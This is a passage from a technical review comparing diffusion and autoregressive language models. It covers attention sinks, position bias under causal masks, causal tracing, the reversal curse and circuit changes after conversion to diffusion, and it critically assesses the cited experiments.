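The third model in the study, MMaDA-8B, is a diffusion model for text and images. It also has bidirectional attention, but its sinks mostly stay in one place, so bidirectional attention allows sinks to move but doesn't always make them move.

In *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked sink movement using the average position of the sinks at each step, weighted by the attention they received. This average hardly changed in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, but its variance was orders of magnitude larger in LLaDA and Dream. The contrast between Qwen and Dream is the most informative, because Dream was initialized with weights from a Qwen model. Conversion to diffusion seems to have turned a fixed sink into a moving one. However, the conversion changed both the attention mask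 and the training objective, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

Part of this contrast comes from the measurement itself, because newly written tokens can change the attention between existing tokens in LLaDA and Dream but not in a causal model.

Myrzakhan and colleagues also report that sinks drift from earlier to later positions in both diffusion models, whereas Rulli and colleagues saw them move left in Dream. The two findings may be compatible because Myrzakhan and colleagues combined all heads and layers, while Rulli and colleagues described individual heads and found the leftward movement mainly in early layers.

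Zhang and colleagues attribute some of the movement to diffusion models often using mask tokens as sinks. When the program replaces a mask token with a word, the model may need another sink. Rulli and colleagues found that mask tokens made up 37 per cent of the sinks in LLaDA and 32 per cent in Dream.

### What happens when researchers remove the sinks

Rulli and colleagues tested how much each model depends on its sinks by blocking attention to them. At every step, they used the previous step's attention to identify the strongest sinks in each head and layer, then set the attention scores for those tokens to minus infinity. They ran the test on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming problems). The table gives the share of correct answers.

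| Model | Test | No sinks removed | 1 removed | 5 removed | 10 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| LLaDA-8B | GSM8K | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Dream-7B | GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| MMaDA-8B | GSM8K | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HumanEval | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LLaDA-8B | HumanEval | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
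| Dream-7B | HumanEval | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| MMaDA-8B | HumanEval | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

Removing one sink made Llama useless on both tests, while the diffusion models' scores fell little or not at all. Rulli and colleagues describe the loss for diffusion models as "smaller than 1%", but Dream's score on GSM8K fell by three percentage points. Removing ten sinks substantially lowered LLaDA's and MMaDA's scores on GSM8K.

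The comparison with Llama is not exact. For Llama, the researchers chose the sinks from the last token's attention alone, but for the diffusion models they used the whole attention map. Choosing sinks from the previous step could also make the diffusion models look more robust than they are. If a sink moves between steps, the program blocks its old position and leaves the new one unblocked. Llama's sink stays in place, so the same procedure always blocks it.

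An experiment on image generation avoids this timing problem. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) identified and blocked the strongest sink within the same step of Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator built on a transformer. They confirmed that the sink's share of attention fell from as much as 9.5 per cent to almost nothing. Across 553 prompts, the images matched their descriptions as well as before, whether the researchers blocked sinks in one layer or three. However, the images changed about six times as much as when they blocked the same number of random tokens. Blocking sinks can therefore change the output without lowering the score. Wu and Summa also blocked sinks in far fewer layers than Rulli and colleagues, so their experiment is a milder test of whether the model depends on them.

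Rulli and colleagues offer two reasons why diffusion language models are robust to losing attention sinks. Bidirectional attention gives each position more tokens to attend to when a sink is unavailable. The sampler also keeps only the most confident predictions at each step, so it may postpone the positions that the missing sink affects most. The first reason concerns the attention mask and the second the generation method, but the experiment changes neither.

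Testing models described earlier could separate the two possible causes. WeDLM denoises with a causal mask, so if it broke down as Llama did, the mask would be the more likely cause. Repeating the experiment on LLaDA with random remasking could test the role of confidence.

Myrzakhan and colleagues applied the idea to pruning, which makes a model smaller by deleting weights that seem unimportant. Pruning methods for autoregressive models often protect the sinks, but Myrzakhan and colleagues reduced the influence of sink tokens on the choice of weights to delete. With half of LLaDA's weights removed, this change raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 52.70 to 53.18 with one standard pruning method and from 52.34 to 52.36 with another. The gains are small, but they suggest that LLaDA does not need that protection for sinks.

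### Attention floating

*Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, by Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), describes much the same movement as "attention floating", in which the tokens receiving the most attention are spread over several positions and change across layers and denoising steps. In one example from LLaDA's first layer, the main position moved from about 17 to 34 after step 14, and to 46 after step 26. The researchers identify floating tokens with the same kind of threshold that Rulli and colleagues use for sinks.

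Dai and colleagues also added up the attention that these tokens received in each layer. The total was lower in LLaDA and Dream than in Llama and Qwen, where a single start-of-text token received most of the attention that went to sinks. Floating tokens were mainly newlines (61 per cent) and end-of-text tokens (29 per cent). Mask tokens made up 2 per cent, far below the roughly one third that Rulli and colleagues found in LLaDA and Dream. The difference may arise because Dai and colleagues averaged the attention over all heads before looking for floating tokens, which can hide sinks that occur in only a few heads.

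To study the role of depth, they separated each attention score into two parts:

$$q\cdot k=\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\theta.$$

The lengths of the query and key determine the first part, and the angle $\theta$ between them determines the second. In the shallowest layers, neither part clearly favoured floating tokens. In the middle layers, both parts raised their scores. After about layer 20, the lengths lowered their scores and only the angle still raised them, while tokens with more meaning began to score higher. Heads that retrieve relevant passages from the prompt were most common in the middle and deeper layers. Dai and colleagues infer that the model first uses floating tokens to organize the text and later concentrates on its content.

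Their broader claim is that floating attention helps diffusion models learn from documents in the prompt. They tested this on five sets of factual questions, first without documents and then with retrieved passages:

| Model | Average without documents | Average with documents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 28.89 | 36.25 | 7.37 |
| Qwen | 28.09 | 37.74 | 9.64 |
| Dream | 26.16 | 39.39 | 13.23 |
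| LLaDA | 22.52 | 48.20 | 25.68 |

The diffusion models gained more, and in further tests they were less sensitive to irrelevant documents and to the position of the useful one. But the evidence that floating attention explains this is only correlational. The models differ in training data, masks and objectives, and Dai and colleagues never blocked the floating tokens to see whether the advantage disappeared. Dream and Qwen are a closer match than LLaDA and Llama, and their gains differ much less.

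Dai and colleagues also traced attention through all the layers. When they moved the useful document, the strongest flow in LLaDA moved with it, but in Llama the strongest flow stayed on the start-of-text token. This method multiplies attention weights and leaves out the value vectors. If the start-of-text token has a small value vector, as sinks usually do, it can dominate the calculated flow while contributing little to the answer. The Llama result is therefore weak evidence that the model fails to use the document.

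### Giving a diffusion model its own sink token

Zhang and colleagues added a dedicated sink token to diffusion models during training. All other tokens can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself. This gives a bidirectional model something like the first token of a causal model, which every position can attend to and whose vectors later text can't change.

They trained three versions of each model: one with the extra token, one without it, and one with gated attention. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks.

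| Model | Ordinary diffusion | Extra sink token | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, started from Qwen2.5 | 40.6 | 45.8 | 42.9 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, started from Qwen2.5 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 47.2 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch | 34.4 | 39.9 | 37.7 |

The extra token improved most scores but not all. In the larger model, for example, it slightly lowered two of the eight benchmark scores. The gain was also much smaller at 1.5 billion parameters than at 0.5 billion, so it might shrink further in a model the size of LLaDA.

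Putting the token at the end of the text worked about as well as putting it at the beginning, and using two or four tokens brought no clear further improvement. The researchers also tried setting the token's value vector to zero in every layer. The head's output is then

$$o_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}v_j}{e^{s_{i0}}+\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score for ordinary token $j$ and $s_{i0}$ is the score for the added token. The added token contributes nothing to the numerator, but its term in the denominator lets the weights on the ordinary tokens add up to less than one. This version performed about as well as the original, which is strong support for the softmax explanation. The models benefited from the extra token even when it could pass no information to the others.

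Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the added sink staying in the same place at every step, but their experiments do not isolate that cause. The sink also gives the model somewhere to put unneeded attention weight other than a real word or a mask token, which could help even if the sink moved. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training a model whose extra token changes position between steps.

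LLaDA is almost unharmed when one sink is blocked after training because other tokens can take its place. Adding a token during training can still produce these gains because it lets the model learn to rely on a better sink.

### Sinks without softmax

State-space models have no softmax in their sequence mixers, so the usual reason for an attention sink does not apply. In the matrix form of Mamba-2, a position's weights on earlier tokens can all be close to zero, so the layer can add almost nothing to the residual stream without putting weight on an irrelevant token.

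The direct evidence is limited but suggests the same conclusion. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite *Mamba Knockout* (Endy and colleagues, 2025), a study of Mamba, as one of two reports of architectures with little or no sink. Even without sinks, early tokens could strongly influence a recurrent model through its state. In hybrid models, the softmax layers have to distribute their full attention weight at every position, so they could form sinks even if the recurrent layers around them do not.

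## Position, information flow and the reversal curse under a causal mask

Under a causal mask, information moves only from earlier positions to later ones. This lets a transformer work out word order without position encodings, gives early tokens more influence in deep networks, and prevents later text from changing the vectors at earlier positions. In the "reversal curse", a model that has learned "A is B" fails to recall that B is A. Experiments that vary the mask and the training objective separately suggest that the objective causes this failure, though some researchers attribute it to the one-way flow of information.

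### Word order without position encodings

Most transformers add position encodings because attention alone ignores word order, but a causal transformer can do without them. Suppose a text begins with a start-of-text marker, and one head gives the same score to every token it can attend to. The marker is at position 1, so the head at position $n$ can attend to $n$ tokens and gives each a weight of $1/n$. If the marker's value is 1 and all other values are 0, the head outputs $1/n$. In "Rain fell all night", the output is 1/2 at "Rain", 1/3 at "fell", 1/4 at "all" and 1/5 at "night". Later layers can use this number to tell the positions apart.

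Without the mask, every position attends to all five tokens and the head outputs 1/5 everywhere. Other attention weights would not let the model recover word order. In "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", the word "dog" can attend to the same three words, so it gets the same vector in both sentences at every layer. A bidirectional model such as LLaDA therefore needs position encodings.

Most papers credit this finding to Adi Haviv and colleagues (2022), who successfully trained causal transformers without position encodings, and to Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues (2023). *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) cites a 2019 proof by Tsai and colleagues that causal attention depends on token order. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) disputes the usual credit, arguing that people who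 built earlier generations of language models already knew the explanation but never formally published it.

Researchers disagree about what trained models do with this information. According to Wu and colleagues, Kazemnejad's group suggested the mask might imitate an ordinary position encoding. Wu and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the mask only makes the model favour early tokens. The 2025 paper on position information emphasizes the similarity between neighbouring vectors. With uniform attention, for example, position 10 averages ten tokens and position 11 averages those ten plus one more, so the two averages are close.

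*LEDiT* (2025) uses the variance of the outputs instead. If the values are independent and have the same variance, an even average of $n$ of them has $1/n$ of that variance. Later positions average more values, so their outputs vary less. LEDiT is an image diffusion transformer that replaces position encodings with causal attention. Because it generates by denoising, the position information must come from the mask, not from autoregressive generation.

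### Why early tokens gain influence with depth

Suppose every position in "Rain fell all" spreads its attention evenly over the words it can attend to. In the first layer, "all" takes a third of its input from each word. In the second layer it again takes a third from each position, but the vector at "fell" is now half "Rain". The table shows how much each word contributes to the vector at "all" as the number of layers grows:

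| Attention layers | "Rain" | "fell" | "all" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Wu and colleagues proved that the same thing happens with uneven attention. They multiply the attention matrices of successive layers and treat entry $(i,j)$ of the product as the probability $P^{(t)}(i,j)$ that position $i$ draws its context from token $j$ at layer $t$. For a causal mask and $N$ tokens, the theorem states that

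$$\lim_{t\to\infty}P^{(t)}(i,1)=1,\qquad P^{(t)}(i,j)\le C\,(1-(j-1)\varepsilon)^t\quad\text{for }1<j\le i,$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1, with $N\varepsilon<1$. Every token except the first loses its influence exponentially, and the bound shrinks faster for later tokens.

The proof assumes that the query and key matrices stay below a fixed size in all layers, and that the product of the value matrices also stays bounded. These conditions keep every allowed attention weight above some minimum. The network in the theorem has one attention head per layer and no position encodings, feed-forward networks or residual connections.

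Wu and colleagues' proofs for other masks match their sink experiments. A sliding window slows the convergence on the first token but doesn't stop it, and a prefix mask spreads the influence over the whole prefix. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens counteract the trend within each layer, but early tokens still gain influence as layers accumulate.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) gives an exact formula for uniform attention over a long text. If $x$ is a token's relative position, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, its influence after $H$ layers has the density

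$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}.$$

With one layer, every token has a density of 1. With two layers, a token 1 per cent of the way into the text has about 6.6 times the density of one in the middle, and with four layers almost 300 times. The paper goes too far in presenting this as the true origin of attention sinks, because each position in the uniform model gives every available token the same weight. The first token gains influence without getting extra weight from any position.

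Residual connections change these contributions because each position also keeps its own vector. If "all" keeps half its vector at each layer and takes the other half from even attention, the contributions after three layers are 0.45 from "Rain", 0.25 from "fell" and 0.30 from "all". The middle word now has the least influence. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) finds that this U-shaped pattern of influence is common when the calculation includes residual connections. This may help explain "lost in the middle", where language models tend to make poor use of information halfway through a long prompt.

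The same paper shows that with residual connections, even infinitely many layers need not cause collapse onto the first token. Whether collapse occurs depends on the total amount of mixing across the attention layers. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the paper's method reduced the average error in predicting each token's influence by about 85 per cent, compared with ignoring residual connections or giving them a fixed weight. Wu and colleagues' theorem therefore identifies one real source of bias towards early tokens, but overstates its effect in complete transformers.

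Without a mask, attention spread evenly over the three words gives each a third of the influence, however many layers the model has. Diffusion models can still have a position bias, because their position encodings and training data can create one. *Differences in Text Generated by Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that diffusion models have a weaker bias towards recent tokens than autoregressive models do.

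### How one-way flow shapes causal tracing

One-way flow affects where researchers can find stored facts with causal tracing, the method that Kevin Meng and colleagues developed in 2022. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the network. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", they would be:

1. In the clean run, the researcher records the internal vectors and the probability of "Paris", say 0.8.
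2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower", and the probability falls to 0.1.
3. In the restoration run, the researcher keeps the noise but copies one vector, or a few adjacent layers' outputs at one position, from the clean run. If the probability rises to 0.45, the restored part has recovered half the loss:

$$\frac{P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}{P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}}=\frac{0.45-0.1}{0.8-0.1}=0.5.$$

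Meng's group found that the early and middle feed-forward layers had a large effect at the last subject token, here "Tower". The causal mask partly explains this location. At "Eiffel", the network has no access to the next word, so "Tower" is the first position that can represent the full name.

Under a causal mask, "Tower" can't attend to the words after it, so its vectors are identical in "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by". *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) cites earlier research which found that autoregressive models gather a subject's attributes at the subject position, largely regardless of which one the prompt requires, and select the relevant one later at the final position. The mask forces this order when the question comes after the subject.

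One-way flow also makes patching experiments easier to interpret. Changing a vector at "Tower" can affect the vectors at "Tower" and the words after it, but not those at "The" and "Eiffel". The researcher can also record the clean vector at "Tower" once and reuse it for any continuation of the sentence.

### Patching when every position interacts

A bidirectional model has neither convenience. The mask tokens in the answer slot come after the subject but can still change its vectors, so the vector at "Tower" may differ depending on whether one or three mask tokens follow the prompt. Park and Jo therefore used the same fully masked input both to extract a subject's vector and to calculate how to edit the fact.

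The runs in a patching experiment on a diffusion model should have the same length, the same number of mask tokens and the same answer tokens already filled in. If the runs come from different denoising steps, a difference at the subject tokens may reflect the partly written answer rather than the fact.

The effect of a patch can also return to the patched position. Restoring "Tower" in layer 5 can change the vectors at "city" and at the mask token in layer 6, and these can change "Tower" again in layer 7. The position of a strong effect therefore doesn't show which route the information took. To find the route, researchers have to block particular connections between positions.

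Guo and colleagues did this in LLaDA. They corrupted the prompt by replacing the subject with mask tokens, which the model had encountered throughout training, instead of adding noise. They then restored the first layer's attention output at the subject, which recovered 0.238 of the lost probability. In further runs, they let the subject tokens attend to only one group of tokens in that layer:

| What the subject could attend to in the first layer | Share of the original effect |
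|---|---|
| Only the words stating the relation, such as "is in the city of" | 84% |
| Only the subject's own tokens | 21% |
| Each token only to itself | 3% |
| Only the mask tokens | 0% |

In LLaDA, the subject position takes in the words of the question straight away, even when they come later in the sentence. An autoregressive model can do this only if the prompt states the relation before the subject. Guo and colleagues found that feed-forward layers 1 to 8 (counting the first layer as 0) then retrieve the fact from the combined representation. Restoring these layers and the first layer's attention recovered 94.3% of the lost probability.

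They also found a second peak in layers 18 to 25 when they restored ten adjacent layers at a time, but it disappeared when they restored one layer at a time. Each feed-forward layer contributed no more than about 0.03, so the peak was a sum of many small effects rather than a second place where the model looked up facts. A causal model could also produce the same false peak.

Park and Jo compared LLaDA with Llama 3 8B, and Dream with Qwen2.5-7B. In all four models, the early effect was centred on the feed-forward layers at the last subject token. It was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both models in a pair recalled with similar confidence.

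The shared location is surprising because every subject token in a bidirectional model can attend to the whole name. Dream could have inherited the location from Qwen, but LLaDA was trained from scratch. The causal mask explains why an autoregressive model can't assemble the subject earlier, but LLaDA must use the same token for another reason. The studies are compatible if LLaDA uses the same position as Llama but stores different information there.

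### One-way flow without attention

A left-to-right state-space model has the same one-way flow without a mask, because it updates its state in order. In the earlier example with inputs 4, 2 and 1, changing the second input from 2 to 6 raises the second state from 4 to 8 and the third from 3 to 5, but leaves the first at 4. The flow stays one-way when layers are stacked, because each layer's output at a position depends only on that position and earlier ones.

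Causal attention has the same structure as Mamba's recurrence, though it keeps a different kind of state. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) describes each attention head as reading a state that summarizes the preceding tokens and then adding the current key and value. Information flows only from left to right in both architectures, so a patch made during causal tracing affects only the current and later positions. In DiffuMamba, a patch can also affect earlier positions because the model also runs a recurrence from right to left.

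### The reversal curse

Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the reversal curse in 2023. In their best-known example, GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

The causal mask stops information from flowing from the end of a training sentence back to its beginning, but it does not block the reverse question. In "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is", her name comes before the answer, so the model can attend to it. The model fails because its weights don't connect her name to her son's, and that depends on which predictions the model learned to make.

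Left-to-right training on "Marie Curie" teaches a model to predict "Curie" from "Marie", but not "Marie" from "Curie". Any-order training includes both predictions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this difference in a network with one attention layer. Let $Y_{A,B}$ be how strongly token B supports the prediction A. Next-token training on "A is B" increases $Y_{B,A}$, which helps the model predict B from A, but does not update $Y_{A,B}$. In the paper's simplest case, the probability of the reverse answer never rises above that of a random guess.

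*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) similarly proves that the reverse connection is exactly zero after training only on forward facts. But it proposes a remedy that keeps the model autoregressive, so it doesn't treat the failure as unavoidable in such models.

### The objective matters more than the mask

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) provide the clearest test in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They trained models on facts of the form "A > B" and, for most facts, also on the reverse, which taught the models that the relation can be reversed. For the test facts, they trained the models on only the forward version and then asked them to recall A from B.

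One group of models had bidirectional attention and learned to restore masked tokens. Another kept the causal mask, but each training text contained a partly masked copy of the fact followed by the complete fact. After "▢ > B", the model had to write "A > B", so it practised predicting A when B was already visible. The researchers also trained versions in which they never masked A:

| Attention | Dataset | A never masked | A sometimes masked |
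|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Simple artificial facts | 0% | 99.5% |
| Causal | Nonsense words | 0% | 16.7% |
| Causal | Fictional celebrities | 0% | 45.0% |
| Bidirectional | Simple artificial facts | 0% | 100% |
| Bidirectional | Nonsense words | 0% | 60.2% |
| Bidirectional | Fictional celebrities | 0% | 86.4% |

Bidirectional attention helped only when the model had to predict A, and models with a causal mask could also succeed in that case. The bidirectional models scored higher on two datasets, but those comparisons were between BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and Gemma 3, with 4 billion. The two models also differ in pretraining, so the gap in scores doesn't isolate the effect of the mask.

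Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had reached a similar conclusion in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GLM, a language model that can be trained either to predict the next token or to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, on invented names and descriptions. After next-token training, the 2-billion-parameter version recalled the description from the name 69 per cent of the time and the name from the description 0 per cent. After blank-filling training, the scores were 72 and 88 per cent. In the 10-billion-parameter version, recall of the name from the description was 0 per cent after next-token training and 74 per cent after blank-filling.

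Lv and colleagues then trained Llama to fill in blanks with bidirectional attention, but restored its causal mask for the test. Its reverse accuracy rose by about 70 percentage points, so a causal mask during generation does not prevent reverse recall. The experiment changed both the mask and the objective during training, so it cannot separate their effects.

Controlled experiments by Ouail Kitouni and colleagues (2024) also favour the training objective as the explanation. According to Jeon and colleagues' summary, models trained to restore text at many different masking rates, much as LLaDA is, had less trouble with reversed facts.

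### How far diffusion models escape the curse

The best-known evidence from a large diffusion model is LLaDA's poem test. Nie and colleagues took 496 pairs of consecutive lines from famous Chinese poems, gave models one line of each pair, and asked for the next or previous line without further training.

| Model | Next line | Previous line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% | 48.4 points |
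| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% | 37.9 points |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% | 6.4 points |

LLaDA performed most consistently across the two directions, but mainly because it was much worse than the others at recalling the next line. It beat Qwen at recalling the previous line by only 4.4 points, which Nie and colleagues call a "large margin". The models were also trained on different texts, and nobody outside the companies knows how often GPT-4o and Qwen encountered these poems, or in what form. The test shows that LLaDA has little preference for one direction, but it can't isolate the cause.

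Jeon and colleagues controlled the new facts more carefully. They fine-tuned five models on facts stated in only one direction, then tested both directions. In the parent–child test, the models learned to name the child from the parent and then had to name the parent from the child.

| Model | T-REx, forward | T-REx, reverse | Parent–child, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 92.3% | 81.5% | 48.3% |
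| Dream 7B | 83.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.3% | 2.8% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

The diffusion models did much better than the autoregressive ones, but were still worse in reverse than forward. Jeon and colleagues suggest that Dream may retain some left-to-right bias from Qwen2.5. Qwen3.5 failed almost completely, even though three quarters of its sequence mixers are recurrent. Replacing most of the attention layers evidently doesn't remove the reversal curse when the model still learns from left to right.

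He, Wei and colleagues (*DiffER*, 2026) argue that diffusion models still suffer from the reversal curse. They trained LLaDA on 1,513 facts of the form "A's parent is B" and then taught it to answer questions. It answered "Who is A's parent?" correctly 92.00 per cent of the time, but "Who is B's child?" only 46.73 per cent and "Whose parent is B?" only 24.92 per cent.

However, "Whose child is A?" scored just 24.45 per cent, although answering it means predicting B from A, the direction the model had learned. A change of wording alone could therefore lower accuracy as much as a change of direction. The question-answering stage also masked only the answers, so it trained the model only to predict B from A. These results show that LLaDA's knowledge is fragile, but not that direction is the main reason.

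He and colleagues also tried to reduce the reversal curse by masking whole names at once and adding some reversed facts and relation exercises, but the two reverse scores rose by only 3.1 and 1.4 points.

### Why masked training transfers to a reversed sentence

Predicting A from B during training isn't quite the same as answering a reversed question. The missing word is to the left of B in the training text "▢ is B", but to the right of B in the question "B is ▢". Jeon and colleagues point out that the masking objective doesn't by itself explain why learning to fill in the first should help a model answer the second.

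In their one-layer network, token B at position $j$ adds

$$\alpha_{ij}\,Y_{A,B}$$

to the score for A at masked position $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. Reversing the sentence changes the attention weight, but both sentences use the same $Y_{A,B}$. This holds if position affects only the queries and keys, as it does in RoPE, the encoding in LLaDA and Dream, which rotates these vectors by an angle that depends on position. If the network instead adds a position vector to each embedding, the values also change with position, and $Y_{A,B}$ no longer has a single value for all positions.

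To test the explanation, the researchers trained one-layer networks on ten-token texts in which A always came before B. All of them reached at least 98 per cent accuracy in the forward direction. Reverse accuracy was 11.5 per cent with learned position vectors, 43.1 per cent with RoPE, and 99.8 per cent with ALiBi, which only adds a distance-dependent term to the attention scores. A causal one-layer network scored zero in reverse. The position encoding can therefore greatly affect reverse accuracy even when the attention and the objective stay the same, though it's unclear how much of this carries over to deep networks.

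Predicting B from A still depends on a different number, $Y_{B,A}$, so the shared $Y_{A,B}$ does not mean that the model stores one fact it can use in either direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs of the same separation in trained models. The internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably tell the step from a fact to its reverse apart from the step from a fact to certain other facts. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, though their tests could have missed a more complex connection.

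Editing experiments are consistent with this. Guo and colleagues changed facts in diffusion models by writing a separate value for each direction into the early feed-forward layers. Accuracy on reverse questions rose from 22.4 to 63.2 per cent in LLaDA and from 20.3 to 83.6 per cent in Dream. Published editing methods for autoregressive models write only the forward direction and gained less than three points.

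## Circuits and features after a transformer is trained to denoise

Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and still has the same layers, heads and vocabulary. Researchers can therefore run the same task on both models and check which of Qwen's circuits remain after the conversion to diffusion. Diffusion models trained from scratch inherit no circuits, but they may still learn familiar mechanisms such as induction heads.

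### Comparing circuits before and after conversion

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared Qwen2.5-7B with Dream, and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA, a diffusion model converted from it. They used four tasks:

| Task | Example | Answer | Tokens in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to ▢ | Mary | 1 |
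| Greater-Than | The movie was released in the year 1975. It became popular in the year ▢ | 1976 | 2 |
| Semantic infilling | The chef chopped the ▢ and added them to the boiling soup. | fresh vegetables | 3 or 4 |
| Countdown | Make 24 from 4, 6 and 8 | 6 * (8 - 4) | 12 or 13 |

Kong and colleagues call indirect object identification and Greater-Than "causal" tasks, because the text on the left is enough to determine the answer. They call semantic infilling and Countdown "global", because each token has to fit the rest of the sequence. To check this grouping, they measured how much Dream's uncertainty about a token fell when the model could also use the text on the right. The same measurement on LLaDA supported the same grouping.

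They then looked for the most important edges, the connections that carry the output of one attention head or feed-forward network to a later one. Activation patching can test an edge using a corrupted prompt, such as one where the names lead to a different answer, but a 7-billion-parameter model has too many edges to test individually. The researchers instead estimated the effects from gradients, using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. For each task and model, they kept the 1,000 edges with the largest estimated effects.

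The calculation used 500 examples per task that both models in a pair had solved, which kept failed attempts out of the comparison. Dream solved 47.7 per cent of the 2,500 Countdown puzzles and Qwen 23.6 per cent, but both models solved only 507 of them. The restriction therefore excluded more than half of the puzzles that Dream solved, and a new method would be most likely to appear in those puzzles.

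The researchers compared the two lists of edges in two ways. Overlap is the number of edges on both lists divided by the number on either. Mean depth is the average layer of the important components,

$$\text{depth}=\frac{\sum_l l\,A_l}{\sum_l A_l},$$

where $A_l$ is the total estimated effect of the components in layer $l$.

| Task | Depth, Qwen → Dream | Overlap | Depth, LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA | Overlap |
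|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.193 | 18.2 → 19.8 | 0.088 |
| Greater-Than | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.290 | 17.3 → 11.7 | 0.054 |
| Semantic infilling | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.225 | 13.1 → 3.9 | 0.018 |
| Countdown | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.008 | 17.1 → 5.3 | 0.032 |

Qwen and Dream share about 324 of their 1,000 edges at an overlap of 0.193, and about 16 at an overlap of 0.008. On Countdown, then, almost none of Qwen's most important connections are among Dream's, and the important computation happens about 12 layers earlier.

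Kong and colleagues conclude that diffusion training keeps inherited circuits where they still suit the task and reorganizes them where the task needs context from both sides. They offer this as a working explanation, limited to the tasks and models they studied.

### Does the change follow the type of task?

Countdown and indirect object identification fit this explanation well, but the other two tasks fit less well. In the Qwen pair, semantic infilling has a higher overlap than indirect object identification, although the explanation predicts that it would need more reorganization. Greater-Than is a causal task, yet its computation moved four to six layers earlier in both pairs. In the LLaMA pair, the causal tasks have the higher overlaps, as predicted, but the two models still share only about 160 edges on indirect object identification.

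Overlap also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt. With a harder corruption, which swapped the roles of the two names, the overlap between Qwen and Dream on indirect object identification rose from 0.193 to 0.390. This increase is far larger than the difference in overlap between that task and semantic infilling. The depths changed little, to 16.2 and 19.1.

Depth is therefore the steadier measure, and it hardly changed whether the researchers kept 50 edges or 1,000. But the depths reported for Dream on semantic infilling are inconsistent. The main result, from three denoising steps, is 3.8, while in an appendix Kong and colleagues report 10.6 with two steps and 10.7 with four. It is hard to see why three steps should give such a different value. If the appendix figures are right, the shift is only about three layers, which is smaller than for Greater-Than, and Countdown would then be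 the only task in the Qwen pair with a very large shift.

Answer length could also explain the shift towards earlier layers. In both pairs, the shift is larger for tasks with more answer tokens, which range from one in indirect object identification to 12 or 13 in Countdown. A diffusion model that has to fill 12 gaps may need its early layers to coordinate them, whatever the task. Kong and colleagues found that the shift did not steadily increase with the number of denoising steps, but they did not vary the number of gaps within a task. Testing Countdown puzzles with short answers, or name prompts with long ones, could separate the effect of length from that of task type.

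The comparison also cannot show which part of the conversion caused the changes, because Dream differs from Qwen in its attention mask, objective and additional training data. Training Qwen further on Dream's data with next-token prediction would show how much overlap disappears through continued training alone. Repeating the Countdown analysis on WeDLM, which kept Qwen's causal mask, would test whether the shift needs bidirectional attention.

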